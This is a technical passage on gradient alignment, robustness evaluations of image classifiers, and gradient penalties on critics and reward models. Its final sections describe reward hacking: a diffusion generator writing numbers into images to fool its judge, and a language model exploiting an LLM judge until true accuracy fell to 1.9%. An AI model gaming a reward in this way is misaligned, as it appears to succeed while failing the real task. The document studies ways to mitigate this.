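$$L(x,y)+\lambda\sum_{k}\Big(1-\cos\big(\nabla_x z_k(x),\,g_k(x)\big)\Big),$$

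where $g_k(x)$ is the target gradient for class $k$. Three recipes set $g_k(x)=r_k-x$, with $r_k$ a fixed training image of class $k$, the average of all its training images, or the one nearest to $x$.

The fourth recipe uses a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images and thereby estimates the direction in which a noisy image $x_t$ becomes more probable. The target is the difference between two such estimates, one for the class and one for images in general:

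$$g_k=\nabla\log p(x_t\mid k)-\nabla\log p(x_t)=\nabla\log p(k\mid x_t).$$

The table gives accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10, with AutoAttack for both kinds of perturbation.

| Network | Training | Clean | Euclidean, 0.5 | 8/255 per component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 93.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-18 | Fixed image | 79.5 | 46.6 | 13.5 |
| ResNet-18 | Class average | 81.4 | 47.3 | 11.2 |
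| ResNet-18 | Nearest image | 80.7 | 42.1 | 7.5 |
| ResNet-18 | Diffusion model | 78.6 | 55.4 | 24.0 |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial, Euclidean | 86.8 | 60.8 | 19.6 |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial, per component | 82.5 | 56.6 | 37.6 |
| Vision transformer | Ordinary | 80.5 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Vision transformer | Fixed image | 78.1 | 15.5 | 0.2 |
| Vision transformer | Class average | 79.0 | 13.7 | 0.2 |
| Vision transformer | Nearest image | 79.0 | 13.9 | 0.2 |
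| Vision transformer | Diffusion model | 85.8 | 61.0 | 22.1 |
| Vision transformer | Adversarial, Euclidean | 72.8 | 43.0 | 8.1 |
| Vision transformer | Adversarial, per component | 62.2 | 42.8 | 24.6 |

The ResNet-18 results are strong evidence that aligning gradients can change a network's behaviour away from the inputs where the gradients are computed. The cosine ignores the gradient's length, so the network did not become robust merely because it was trained to have small gradients. Raising λ made the gradients look more like the target classes and increased robust accuracy.

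Whether the diffusion targets beat adversarial training depended on the dataset. On STL, which has larger images but only 5,000 for training, they gave 43.5% accuracy at 4/255, compared with 28.3% for adversarial training. On CIFAR-100 at 8/255, adversarial training did better, with 14.6% compared with 8.2%.

One weakness of the three simpler recipes is that the targets for different classes all contain $-x$. Take $x=(3,0)$ and two class representatives at $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$. The targets are $(-2,1)$ and $(-2,-1)$. If both logits have the gradient $(-1,0)$, its cosine with each target is 0.89, although the difference between the logits does not respond to the input. A network could therefore largely match the targets with a softmax shift.

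The diffusion targets subtract the part that describes images in general, which removes some of this common component. They are also computed from noisy images, so each target describes how the class probability changes over a blurred neighbourhood. This gives the network some information about finite distances, even though training evaluates its gradient at one point. Ganz and colleagues chose medium noise levels because the targets had little visible meaning at low noise and little to do with the image at high noise. The subtraction and the noise may both help explain the better results, but the experiments do not separate their effects.

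### Gradients copied from images and from robust networks

Chan, Tay and colleagues had tried a less direct way of training for alignment. In their method, JARN, a second network called a discriminator learns to tell real images from the classifier's loss-gradients, which a small layer first rescales, while the classifier learns to fool it. The discriminator checks only whether a gradient looks like some real image, not whether it matches the image it was computed for.

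On MNIST, with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, JARN kept 98.1% accuracy under 40-step PGD, nearly the same as its 98.8% on clean images. Croce and Hein later measured 88.5% for an adversarially trained network at the same limit, so JARN's figure is surprisingly high for a method that uses no adversarial examples. They also tested a CIFAR-10 network that appears to be JARN. Its reported robust accuracy was 15.5%, but AutoAttack reduced this to 0.26%. The PGD version that compares logits reduced it to 0.53% on its own. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, left accuracy at 71.4%, so it would not have revealed the problem by itself.

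A related method copies gradients from a robust network. In *What it Thinks is Important is Important*, Chan, Tay and Ong (2019) took a teacher network adversarially trained on one dataset and retrained its last layer for another. They trained a student on clean images to match the teacher's loss-gradients, using a discriminator and a penalty on the squared difference.

With a teacher from Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the best student kept 43.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 100-step PGD, compared with 45.3% for adversarial training and 22.5% for the retrained teacher. Some students were much less accurate under longer attacks. One variant, which enlarged the images with a learned filter, fell from 58.8% under five steps to 18.7% under 100. A student with an MNIST teacher fell from 63.6% under five steps to 43.5% under 20, the longest attack reported for it. That teacher had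 almost no robustness on CIFAR-10 to pass on, with 0.12% accuracy under 20 steps.

The main experiments used only FGSM and PGD attacks, so the students' robustness is less certain than that of Ganz and colleagues' networks. Ganz and colleagues also object that the teacher's gradients reflect earlier adversarial training, so copying them does not test whether a recognisable appearance is enough to make a network robust.

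### Edge-shaped gradients

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used an edge map as the target for the gradient, which requires neither a teacher nor a generative model. They computed edge strength at each pixel by adding the squares of the horizontal and vertical changes in brightness. For each training image, they picked a class at random, favouring those to which the network assigned higher probability, and penalised the angle between that class's logit-gradient and the edge map.

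A Swin transformer trained this way on ImageNet, a far harder dataset than CIFAR-10, had 76.8% accuracy on clean images and 35.0% under AutoAttack at 4/255. Alignment alone therefore achieved about 60% of the robustness of adversarial training, less than the penalty on gradient size achieved.

This result is more striking because the network could easily have avoided changing its behaviour. The edge map is the same whichever class is picked, so a softmax shift could have aligned every logit-gradient with it. But a shift cannot explain why the correlation between the loss-gradient's size and the edges also rose, from −0.44 to 0.39. The saliency map's correlation with the edges rose to 0.61. This was higher than in the adversarially trained network, which was much more robust, so more alignment with edges does not necessarily mean more robustness.

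Two earlier versions failed. Matching the loss-gradient to the edges had made no progress after 27 epochs. Matching the saliency map, which uses absolute values, did converge, but the network was not robust. Its gradient flipped sign from pixel to pixel, which the absolute value hides. The two linear classifiers in the earlier example have the same absolute-value map, $(1,1)$, yet one withstands changes 19 times as large as the other. Of all these attempts at alignment, matching the saliency map comes closest to satisfying the regularizer only superficially.

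### The "ensemble everything everywhere" defence

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) presented a defence whose gradients looked unusually meaningful. 400 gradient steps turned a uniform grey image into a recognisable picture of the chosen class. They described this as a side-effect of robustness, and the defence also did well under AutoAttack.

The defence gives a network several copies of each image at different resolutions, with noise and other random changes. Separate linear classifiers compute class scores from the activations of the network's layers, and a rule called CrossMax combines these scores. CrossMax subtracts the highest score within each layer, then the highest score for each class across layers, and returns the third-highest resulting score for each class. This reduces the influence of any single overconfident layer.

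In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence with its official code and attacked 100 test images from each dataset with perturbations of up to 8/255. The table shows the defence's accuracy (%) as they improved the attack.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
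| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| Perturbations computed without CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| Gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| More steps, more draws and another loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |

The defence's randomness and its use of CrossMax had both masked its gradients. CrossMax's output depends on only a few of the layers' scores at a time, so a small change in the image can alter which scores it uses. Plots of the loss showed dense spikes, and averaging over random draws left small spikes on a smoother overall shape. The defence had also failed a standard warning test, in which the original attack found only 60% of planted adversarial examples.

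Spikes of this kind need not spoil a picture made with hundreds of steps, because a long search can follow the broad shape of the loss. Even without masking, such a picture may conceal a weakness to small changes. Consider the score

$$s(x_1,x_2)=x_1+\min\big(0.5,\,\max(-0.5,\,20x_2)\big),$$

where $x_1$ is a feature that people recognise and $x_2$ is one that they do not notice. Raising the score over a distance of 10 changes almost only $x_1$, because the contribution of $x_2$ stops growing at 0.025. The result looks meaningful. But at $(0.3,\,0)$ the score is 0.3, and lowering $x_2$ by 0.025 makes it −0.2, which changes the class.

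The first version of the evaluation contained a serious error and reported robust accuracy near zero. Fort (2025) identified the error in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. Each attack round started from the previous round's output, so the perturbations could grow from 8/255 to 160/255 over 20 rounds. Zhang and colleagues corrected the error, and the figures in the table come from the new version.

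Fort measured a preliminary robust accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the defence, and argued that some successful attacks change what people see. A lecture audience given a short list of classes labelled an altered house a road and an altered sea a mountain, as the network did, but these are only two images. Zhang and colleagues found that some of their perturbations were interpretable and others were not. An undefended network usually has no robust accuracy at this limit, so the defence does seem to have changed the network's behaviour, but much less than the original evaluation suggested.

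### Robustness away from the data manifold

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju explain the link through the difference between perturbations along the data manifold and perturbations that leave it. For random noise $u$, with $u_{\text{off}}$ its part perpendicular to the manifold, they measure relative off-manifold robustness by the ratio

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\big]}\;\approx\;\frac{\|\nabla_{\text{off}}f(x)\|^2}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2}.$$

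If the ratio is small, the network responds mainly to changes along the manifold, and its gradient lies close to the manifold. The two sides become equal as the noise shrinks to zero.

A gradient can look like data without being meaningful, because an image's background also looks like data. They therefore distinguish a signal manifold, which contains only the parts of the image that carry information about the class. They prove that the gradients of a Bayes-optimal classifier, the best possible classifier given the true data distribution, lie on this manifold, and hypothesize that gradients look meaningful exactly when they lie on the signal manifold.

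As in the bank example, a gradient penalty favours gradients along the manifold even though it penalises all directions equally. The network can shrink the perpendicular part without raising its classification loss on the data, but shrinking the part along the manifold makes the classes harder to separate.

To test the account, they trained 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10 with a gradient penalty, randomized smoothing or adversarial training at many strengths. They measured responses to random perturbations along and away from the estimated manifold, and compared the networks' gradients with those of a diffusion model. Three regimes appeared with every method:

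- With weak robustness, the network is accurate but still responds strongly to changes that leave the manifold, and its gradients look like noise.
- With Bayes-aligned robustness, it is accurate and responds mainly along the manifold. Its gradients are the most meaningful.
- With excessive robustness, it also stops responding to changes along the manifold. Accuracy drops sharply and the gradients become less meaningful again.

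At high strengths, therefore, robustness does not imply meaningful gradients. Inferring robustness from meaningful gradients is even less justified. The ratio is relative, so a network with a small ratio can still respond strongly in absolute terms. The ratio also averages over random noise, while an attacker looks for the worst direction. Finally, the equality with the gradient holds only as the noise goes to zero, so aligned gradients alone do not establish off-manifold robustness at a finite distance.

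### Alignment in training and alignment in a picture

The edge-trained Swin transformer and the best networks of Ganz and colleagues had ordinary architectures with no randomness or score-combining rule, and training acted directly on their gradients. In such a network, changing the gradient at the training images can also change it at nearby inputs if the function curves little between them. Smooth activations probably help, as they do for penalties on gradient size, but the ResNet-18 results show they are not essential. In "ensemble everything everywhere", the evidence of alignment was a picture produced by large changes, and the network's fine structure was rough and random.

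Training a network directly for aligned gradients can also fail to make it robust. Ganz and colleagues judged that the simpler targets made their vision transformers' gradients more aligned, but these networks kept only about 0.2% accuracy at 8/255. They kept 14% to 15% under the Euclidean limit of 0.5, so their behaviour had changed, but far too little to resist the larger perturbations. The diffusion targets raised accuracy at 8/255 to 22% with the same architecture, which suggests that the information in the target gradient matters more than whether it looks right.

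## Gradient penalties on critics and reward models

Adversarial attacks and saliency maps use a network's input gradient after training. Other methods use one network's input gradient to train another network. In reinforcement learning, for example, a policy (the network that chooses actions) can follow a critic's gradient towards higher estimated reward. An image generator can follow the gradient of a reward model, a network that predicts how much people would like an image.

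### Many small steps along a learned gradient

Suppose that a policy with weights $\theta$ chooses the action $\pi_\theta(s)$ in state $s$, and that a critic gives action $a$ the score $\hat Q(s,a)$. Deterministic policy gradient methods change the weights in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\nabla_a\hat Q(s,a)\big|_{a=\pi_\theta(s)}\;\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(s)\Big].$$

The first factor gives the change in the action that would raise the score, and the second gives the change in the weights that would produce that change in the action. For an image generator, the action is the image, and the first factor is the reward model's gradient with respect to the pixels. D'Oro and Jaśkowski (2020) point out in *How to Learn a Useful Critic?* that this update never uses the critic's value, although ordinary training fits only the value.

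Each update moves the action slightly, but the moves add up. If 500 updates each move it by 0.01 in the same direction, it ends up 5 from where it started, and the critic's score has changed by the integral of its gradient along that path. Nothing in this update limits the total distance, whereas an attack on a classifier has a size limit.

Take a critic for one-dimensional actions,

$$\hat Q(a)=a+6a^2-4a^3,$$

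and a penalty on slopes above 1 that training measures only at $a=0$ and $a=1$. The slope, $1+12a-12a^2$, equals 1 at both actions, so the penalty is zero. Yet the score climbs by 3 between them, because the slope reaches 4 halfway. If the slope never exceeded 1, the score could climb by at most 1. If the true return is simply $a$, this critic overstates the gain by 2, although it still points the policy in the right direction.

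### Flat spots and false peaks

A critic can fail by being flat at the policy's current action. If narrow bumps cancel the critic's gradient at the sampled actions, a policy at one of those actions receives no update, even if the score varies a lot farther away. This failure is easy to notice because learning stalls.

Early generative adversarial networks (GANs) had a similar problem. In a GAN, a generator makes images and a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)* (Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues, 2021) recounts an earlier proof that the gradient passed to the generator vanishes as the discriminator approaches optimality.

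False peaks are harder to notice. The critic

$$\hat Q(a)=a+48a^2(1-a)^2$$

has the correct value and the correct slope at both $a=0$ and $a=1$ if the true return is $a$. But it peaks near $a=0.52$ with a score of about 3.5, where the true return is 0.52. A policy that starts at 0 and takes small steps uphill stops at this peak. Its score rises the whole way, so only a separate measurement of the return would reveal the problem. A false peak can also lie beyond the sampled actions, where no data constrain the score.

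### A penalty between real and generated images

Wasserstein GANs replace the discriminator with a critic whose slope should be at most 1 everywhere. Under that limit, the largest possible gap between the critic's average scores on real and generated images equals the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that images must move to turn one distribution into the other.

Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, judged that enforcing a slope condition everywhere was intractable. Their method, WGAN-GP, adds the penalty

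$$10\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat x}\big[(\|\nabla f(\hat x)\|-1)^2\big],$$

where $f$ is the critic and each $\hat x$ is a random point on a straight line between a real and a generated image. They chose a slope of exactly 1 because the best critic has that slope along the lines that join each generated image to its ideal real counterpart. This choice also penalises flat spots. However, nobody knows the ideal counterparts during training, so the method pairs images at random. The penalty reaches the space between samples, but only at random points, and it leaves the space beyond them free.

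The method made training much more reliable. Gulrajani and colleagues trained 200 random architectures on small ImageNet images. With WGAN-GP, 189 of them scored above 5 on a standard measure of image quality, compared with 42 for an ordinary GAN.

Korotin, Kolesov and Burnaev (2022), in *Kantorovich Strikes Back! Wasserstein GANs are not Optimal Transport?*, measured how close such critics come to the ideal one. They began with a function of known slope,

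$$u(x)=\min_n\big(\|x-a_n\|+b_n\big),$$

which has slope 1 almost everywhere. They moved every sample along this function's gradient, which makes $u$ a best critic for telling the original samples from the moved ones. On images of faces, the overall cosine between the WGAN-GP critic's gradient and the true one was above 0.9, but the gradient vectors themselves were inaccurate. In tests with up to 128 dimensions, every method they compared misjudged the Wasserstein distance, usually by a notable amount. The penalty had therefore produced roughly the right direction without the intended slope. Korotin and colleagues did not train generators on these critics, so the benchmark does not show how much the errors matter.

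Stanczuk and colleagues also conclude that the WGAN-GP loss is not a meaningful estimate of the Wasserstein distance. They found that methods that estimated the distance better on small batches of images generated worse images, and they credit WGAN-GP's success to the regularization of the critic. The penalty improved training without making the estimate accurate, as it was meant to, which is almost the reverse of a network satisfying a penalty without changing its behaviour.

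### Limits that hold everywhere

*Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) limits the network's slope by dividing each layer's weight matrix $W$ by its spectral norm $\sigma(W)$, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. If the activation functions have slopes of at most 1, no layer can move two inputs farther apart, so the whole network has a slope of at most 1 at every input. This limit does not depend on samples, so it also prevents steep stretches between them and would rule out both example critics.

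In the benchmark of Korotin and colleagues, however, spectral normalization matched the true gradient's direction less well than the gradient penalty did, and it failed to recover the best critic even in two dimensions. They suspect that it restricts the functions the network can represent.

A limit on the critic's slope, even if perfectly enforced, does not correct a gradient that points in the wrong direction. If the true return is $a$, the critic $\hat Q(a)=-a$ has a slope of size 1 everywhere, so it satisfies a limit of 1. A policy that follows this critic's gradient for a distance of 5 raises the critic's score by 5 and lowers the true return by 5.

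The limit bounds the error near known data. Suppose the critic and the true return agree at some action and both have slopes of at most $L$. At a distance $d$ from that action, each changes by at most $Ld$, so the critic can overstate the return by at most $2Ld$. With $L=1$, this bound is 0.1 at a distance of 0.05 but 10 at a distance of 5.

A slope limit also does little if a network can meet it by scaling down its scores, as a classifier can with its logits. Scaling leaves every false peak in place, so an optimiser that rescales its updates, such as Adam, would follow nearly the same path.

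### Averaging over noise

TD3, a reinforcement learning method from *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018), uses finite noise. It trains two critics towards the target

$$y=r+\gamma\min_{i=1,2}\hat Q_i\big(s',\,\pi(s')+\varepsilon\big),$$

where $r$ is the reward, $\gamma$ is the discount on future reward, $s'$ is the next state, and $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise clipped to a fixed range. The thesis *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that policies tend to overfit to peaks in the critic, and that the noise gives nearby actions similar values.

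Averaging helps more when the peak is narrow. With noise spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, a triangular peak 3 high and 0.1 wide adds at most 0.15 to the average. The false peak in the earlier example is also about 3 high but fills the whole interval between the samples, so it still adds 1.6.

TD3's noise also enters only the training target. It keeps a narrow peak at the next action from raising the scores of earlier actions, but the policy still follows the unsmoothed gradient of the first critic. On a simulated four-legged robot, TD3 reached a return of 4,372, compared with 889 for the same paper's version of DDPG. TD3 makes several changes to DDPG, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the noise.

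### Training the gradient itself

D'Oro and Jaśkowski address the direction problem by training the critic's gradient. Let $\delta(s,a)$ be the true value minus the critic's score. They prove that the error in the policy update is at most

$$\frac{L_\pi}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_s\big\|\nabla_a\delta(s,a)\big|_{a=\pi(s)}\big\| ,$$

where $L_\pi$ limits how fast the policy's actions change with its weights. With $\gamma=0.99$, the bound is 100 times the average gradient error, multiplied by $L_\pi$. An error in the critic's value that is the same for every action has no effect on the update.

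The true gradient is unknown, so their method, MAGE, learns a differentiable model of the environment. From this model it computes the temporal-difference error $\hat\delta$, the gap between the critic's score and the reward plus the discounted score of the next state. The critic then minimises

$$\|\nabla_a\hat\delta\|+\lambda\,|\hat\delta| .$$

This requires double backpropagation, which adds little computation here because actions have few components. Training on the gradient term alone got stuck in degenerate solutions, and D'Oro and Jaśkowski do not know why. With both terms, MAGE learned at least as fast as three other methods on every simulated control task over the first 100,000 steps. One of the three differed from MAGE only in that it trained the critic on values alone, so the gradient term probably caused the faster learning.

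Like a gradient penalty, MAGE checks the gradient only at particular actions. The critic with the false peak at 0.52 has a perfect gradient at 0 and 1, so checking only those two actions would not reveal the peak. MAGE's advantage is that it retrains the critic at the actions the current policy takes. If the gradient is right at every action along the path, its integral over the path is also right.

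### Image generators that follow a reward

*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) trained an image generator using the gradients of fixed reward models. The method, DRaFT, raised scores from an aesthetic predictor more than 200 times faster than reinforcement learning without reward gradients. The images improved at first, but the generator eventually produced nearly the same high-scoring image every time. Randomly switching off 95% of the predictor's units did not prevent this.

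A failed variant of DRaFT suggests that reward gradients can change over short distances. DRaFT can add a little noise to a finished image, remove it, and compute a new reward gradient for the resulting image. Clark and colleagues tried to save time by reusing the first image's gradient, but training became unstable. They suggest that the gradients at the two images may differ too much, but they did not measure the difference.

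Following one reward model's gradient can still raise a generator's score on another. The original generator scored 0.270 on HPSv2, a model of human preferences, and a generator trained on HPSv2 scored 0.354. Training on a different preference model, PickScore, raised the HPSv2 score to 0.287, a gain about a fifth as large.

Over-optimisation also occurs without reward gradients. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that a generator trained to draw a given number of animals learned to write the number in the picture, which fooled the network judging it. Writing a number is a large, recognisable change to the image, so smoothing the reward over tiny changes would probably not prevent it. In another test, the reward was the difficulty of compressing the image, and the generator ended up producing noise. That reward was calculated correctly but did not measure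 how good the picture was, so a more accurate gradient would not have helped.

A common remedy for over-optimisation is to penalise the generator for moving away from its original version. *VARD* (2025) reports that without this penalty, image fidelity tends to fall as the reward rises. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) notes that such penalties often require unstable training or noisy gradient estimates, and that using reward gradients directly without over-optimisation remains an open problem.

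### Flattening the reward

Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, leave the reward model $r$ unchanged but give the generator the lowest reward within a small distance $\rho$ of its image. They approximate it with one step down the reward gradient:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\rho}r(x+\delta)\;\approx\;r\!\left(x-\rho\,\frac{\nabla r(x)}{\|\nabla r(x)\|}\right)\;\approx\;r(x)-\rho\,\|\nabla r(x)\| .$$

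To first order, as the last expression shows, this amounts to a gradient penalty on the generator's choice of image. It leaves the reward model's steep regions in place but lowers the generator's reward for images that fall in them. Kim and Sim also perturb the generator's weights in a similar way.

The next table gives average scores for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on one set of prompts. All training used HPSv2, so the other two reward models are independent checks. AlignProp and ReFL are other methods that follow a reward gradient.

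| Training | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
| DRaFT | 26.87 | 20.67 | 0.126 |
| DRaFT, flattened | 28.28 | 20.91 | 0.191 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 20.21 | 0.032 |
| AlignProp, flattened | 32.02 | 21.53 | 0.528 |
| ReFL | 34.95 | 21.96 | 0.794 |
| ReFL, flattened | 35.81 | 22.13 | 0.903 |

On its own, AlignProp raised the training reward but lowered PickScore, a sign of over-optimisation. Flattening improved all three scores for every method, so it did more than restrain the generator. A study with 17 people supports the results, though Kim and Sim consider it too small to be conclusive.

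The reason for the improvement is less certain. During one DRaFT run, the drop in reward within the distance $\rho$ correlated at −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward, but the drop and the scores could both simply have changed as training went on. The best value of $\rho$ was only 0.01. If that is the Euclidean length over a whole 512 by 512 colour image, as the formula implies, the average change per component is about 0.00001, several hundred times smaller than one brightness level. Flattening the reward at that scale can remove very fine ripples but not a broad false peak.

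Language models need a different approach because text is discrete, so there is no gradient with respect to it. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues penalise the gradient of the expected reward with respect to the policy's weights. They trained a small model on school mathematics problems, with another language model as the judge. The trained model's true accuracy started at 37.5%. Training without regularization lowered it to 1.9%, while training with a penalty on distance from the original model raised it to 55.5%, and training with the gradient penalty raised it to 67.8%. In a similar run with an even smaller model, the gradient grew as the policy began to exploit the judge.

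Ackermann and colleagues' theory explains why steepness in a learned reward is a warning sign. If two similar answers can differ in true reward by at most 0.1, but their learned rewards differ by more than 3, the learned reward must be wrong about at least one of them. If a tenth of the answer pairs are like this, their bound implies that the learned reward's excess loss on preference comparisons is at least 0.037. A flat reward can be wrong too. They warn that their penalty could cause reward hacking if the reward has flat but incorrect peaks, though they did not see this happen.

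### Why a frozen reward model is different

Online training may answer the worry about sampled points, because it moves the penalty to wherever the policy goes. WGAN-GP normally trains its critic five times for each generator update, using newly generated images each time. If the generator reaches a false peak, its images there become training data, so the critic learns to score them lower and the penalty moves with them. Because the penalty uses random points, the critic also has less influence over where training measures it than a network that learns to mask its gradients has under FGSM training. In reinforcement learning, the environment similarly provides true rewards for the policy's new actions.

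A frozen reward model finishes training before the tuned generator produces any images, so it gets no labels for those images, and a gradient penalty can act only on images from other sources. Neither Kim and Sim nor Ackermann and colleagues penalised the reward model's input gradient during its training, so the effects of doing so have to be inferred. Results on image classifiers suggest that the penalty would flatten the reward around new images similar to the training images, especially with smooth activations. They give little reason to expect the same after hundreds of updates have made the generator's images very different from the training images.

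A gradient penalty needs no labels, so developers could keep applying it as the generator changes. This could make the reward less steep at the new images, but it could not provide information about which of them people prefer. Ackermann and colleagues mention that developers can update a reward model with fresh judgments of the policy's outputs, which is expensive.

When no fresh judgments are available, the bound $2Ld$ suggests limiting the distance $d$ as well as the slope $L$. Clark and colleagues tried to reduce over-optimisation by limiting how far the generator moves, though they did not combine this with a slope limit. They tested stopping early, penalising distance from the original generator, and scaling down the change in the weights after training. When they trained on HPSv2 and evaluated with PickScore, scaling down the change worked best.
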